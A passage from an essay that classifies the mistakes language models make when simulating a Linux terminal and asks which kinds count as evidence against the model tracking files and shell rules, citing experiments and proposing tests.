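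A friend and a model might also make different kinds of mistakes. A friend without notes should do worse as the number of files grows and more time passes. A model can read the exact transcript, as long as the text is still in its context window, but it can pick the wrong line. Its errors should increase when the transcript contains similar names or old versions of the same file. ChatGPT's mix-up with the overwritten "go go" program fits the model's pattern better, though people confuse versions too.

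These predictions are rough because a good enough imitation of a Linux expert would produce the same output as a good imitation of Linux. A researcher could test the question more directly by giving the same commands to a base model, as a plain log, and to a chat-tuned model with Degrave's instruction. The researcher could then tell the chat model that a beginner, an expert or a forgetful friend is playing the terminal. If its errors changed to suit the player, the imagined person would be partly shaping the output, but if they stayed the same, assuming such a person would explain very little.

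### What the mistakes count against

Some wrong outputs show only that the model couldn't finish a calculation or hadn't been given the information it needed. They aren't evidence that it lacks a representation of the machine.

| Mistake | Example | What it mainly counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Lost fact | A listing omits a saved file | One shared record of the files, if the text is still available |
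| Misapplied rule | `sort` rearranges the letters in a single line | General rules for how shells behave |
| Miscount | A nine-byte file has ten bytes | Computing power |
| Invented fact | An imaginary server returns a made-up page | Usually nothing, because the information was missing |
| Smooth continuation from a false step | A wrong output followed by a source file that matches it | A machine kept separately from the text |

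When a model loses a fact, this is evidence against representation only if the fact was still in the context window. LangChain's program, for example, removed old commands from the prompt, so no model could have remembered them. Even when the fact is still in the context window, a model may use it in answering one command and miss it in answering another. ChatGPT left `a`, `b`, `c` and `d` out of a later listing, although it had twice printed their contents correctly. On a real computer, both commands read the same disk. ChatGPT seems to have produced each answer separately, as Tang and colleagues found with boxes. This is strong evidence that it did not represent a complete machine, but hardly any evidence that it did not track individual files.

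Misapplied rules are the best evidence that the model hasn't learned general rules, because it has all the information it needs and the calculation is easy. Park and Choi tested a related weakness. They taught models a broad rule about the remainders of numbers, then introduced an exception for a group they had held back, while repeating the earlier examples. The models often applied the broad rule to the new group, as expected. But when the models learned the exception, they also changed answers that should have stayed the same. This happened both when the researchers retrained the models and when they put the examples in the prompt.

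A shell has many exceptions of this kind. If a user makes one folder read-only, the model should refuse to save files there but still save them everywhere else. A model that also refused in other folders would have learned the right rule but applied it too widely. Park and Choi's experiment shows only the behaviour, and they say further work is needed to find the shared internal states they think cause it.

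Miscounting is much weaker evidence about whether the model represents a file. ChatGPT could have had the exact text of "hi there" available and still failed to count its characters in one pass. Letting the model write out the steps is a way to check. If it then gets the right number, as the Qwen Team's model did when it counted 53 bytes letter by letter, it had the file's contents all along. Errors that always went the same way would be more serious, because they would suggest that the model was using a wrong rule. ChatGPT's errors weren't consistent. It sometimes left out the character that ends a line, but it included that character when it correctly counted six bytes for "Ho Ho".

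The model has to invent facts when a user asks for something the transcript doesn't determine, such as the contents of an unseen web page. Regenerating the reply can show that the contents weren't fixed beforehand, which is further evidence against a complete machine. It doesn't show whether the model can keep track of the page after printing it. Invented facts that contradict the transcript belong with the lost facts instead.

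The hardest case to interpret is when the model makes a mistake and continues smoothly from it, because it has to track the mistake in order to build on it. In the plainly prompted simulator of ALFWorld, the agent succeeded at 97% of tasks, but at only 3% in the replay. The simulator may have kept a good record of a world in which a wrong verb worked. That would count against the model's knowledge of the game's rules but support the claim that it tracks facts.

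A model may also represent an inconsistency internally and continue anyway. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) tested language models on stories in which a character acted either in keeping with an established trait or against it. Using the activations at the end of the key sentence, a probe could tell the coherent stories from the incoherent ones about 80% of the time. Its accuracy was usually much lower at the end of the story, especially with smaller models. If the same happens in simulated terminals, a model might briefly represent a contradiction that it never mentions, particularly when its instructions forbid explanations.

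The "go veeeeely" program shows why it can be hard to find where ChatGPT made a mistake. ChatGPT printed the program's output first and the source file afterwards. It may have represented the copied file wrongly from the start, in which case the output and the listing both correctly reflected the same wrong file. Or it may have represented the file correctly, made a mistake when it ran the program, and then changed the file to match the output.

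A researcher could tell these possibilities apart by going back several times to the moment before the program ran and displaying the file instead. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a conversation with a language model can branch like this at any point. If the file contained "go veeeeely" in most of the branches, the error would have come from copying it. If it contained only "veeeeely", as it should, ChatGPT would have had the right file until its own wrong output led it to print a different one.
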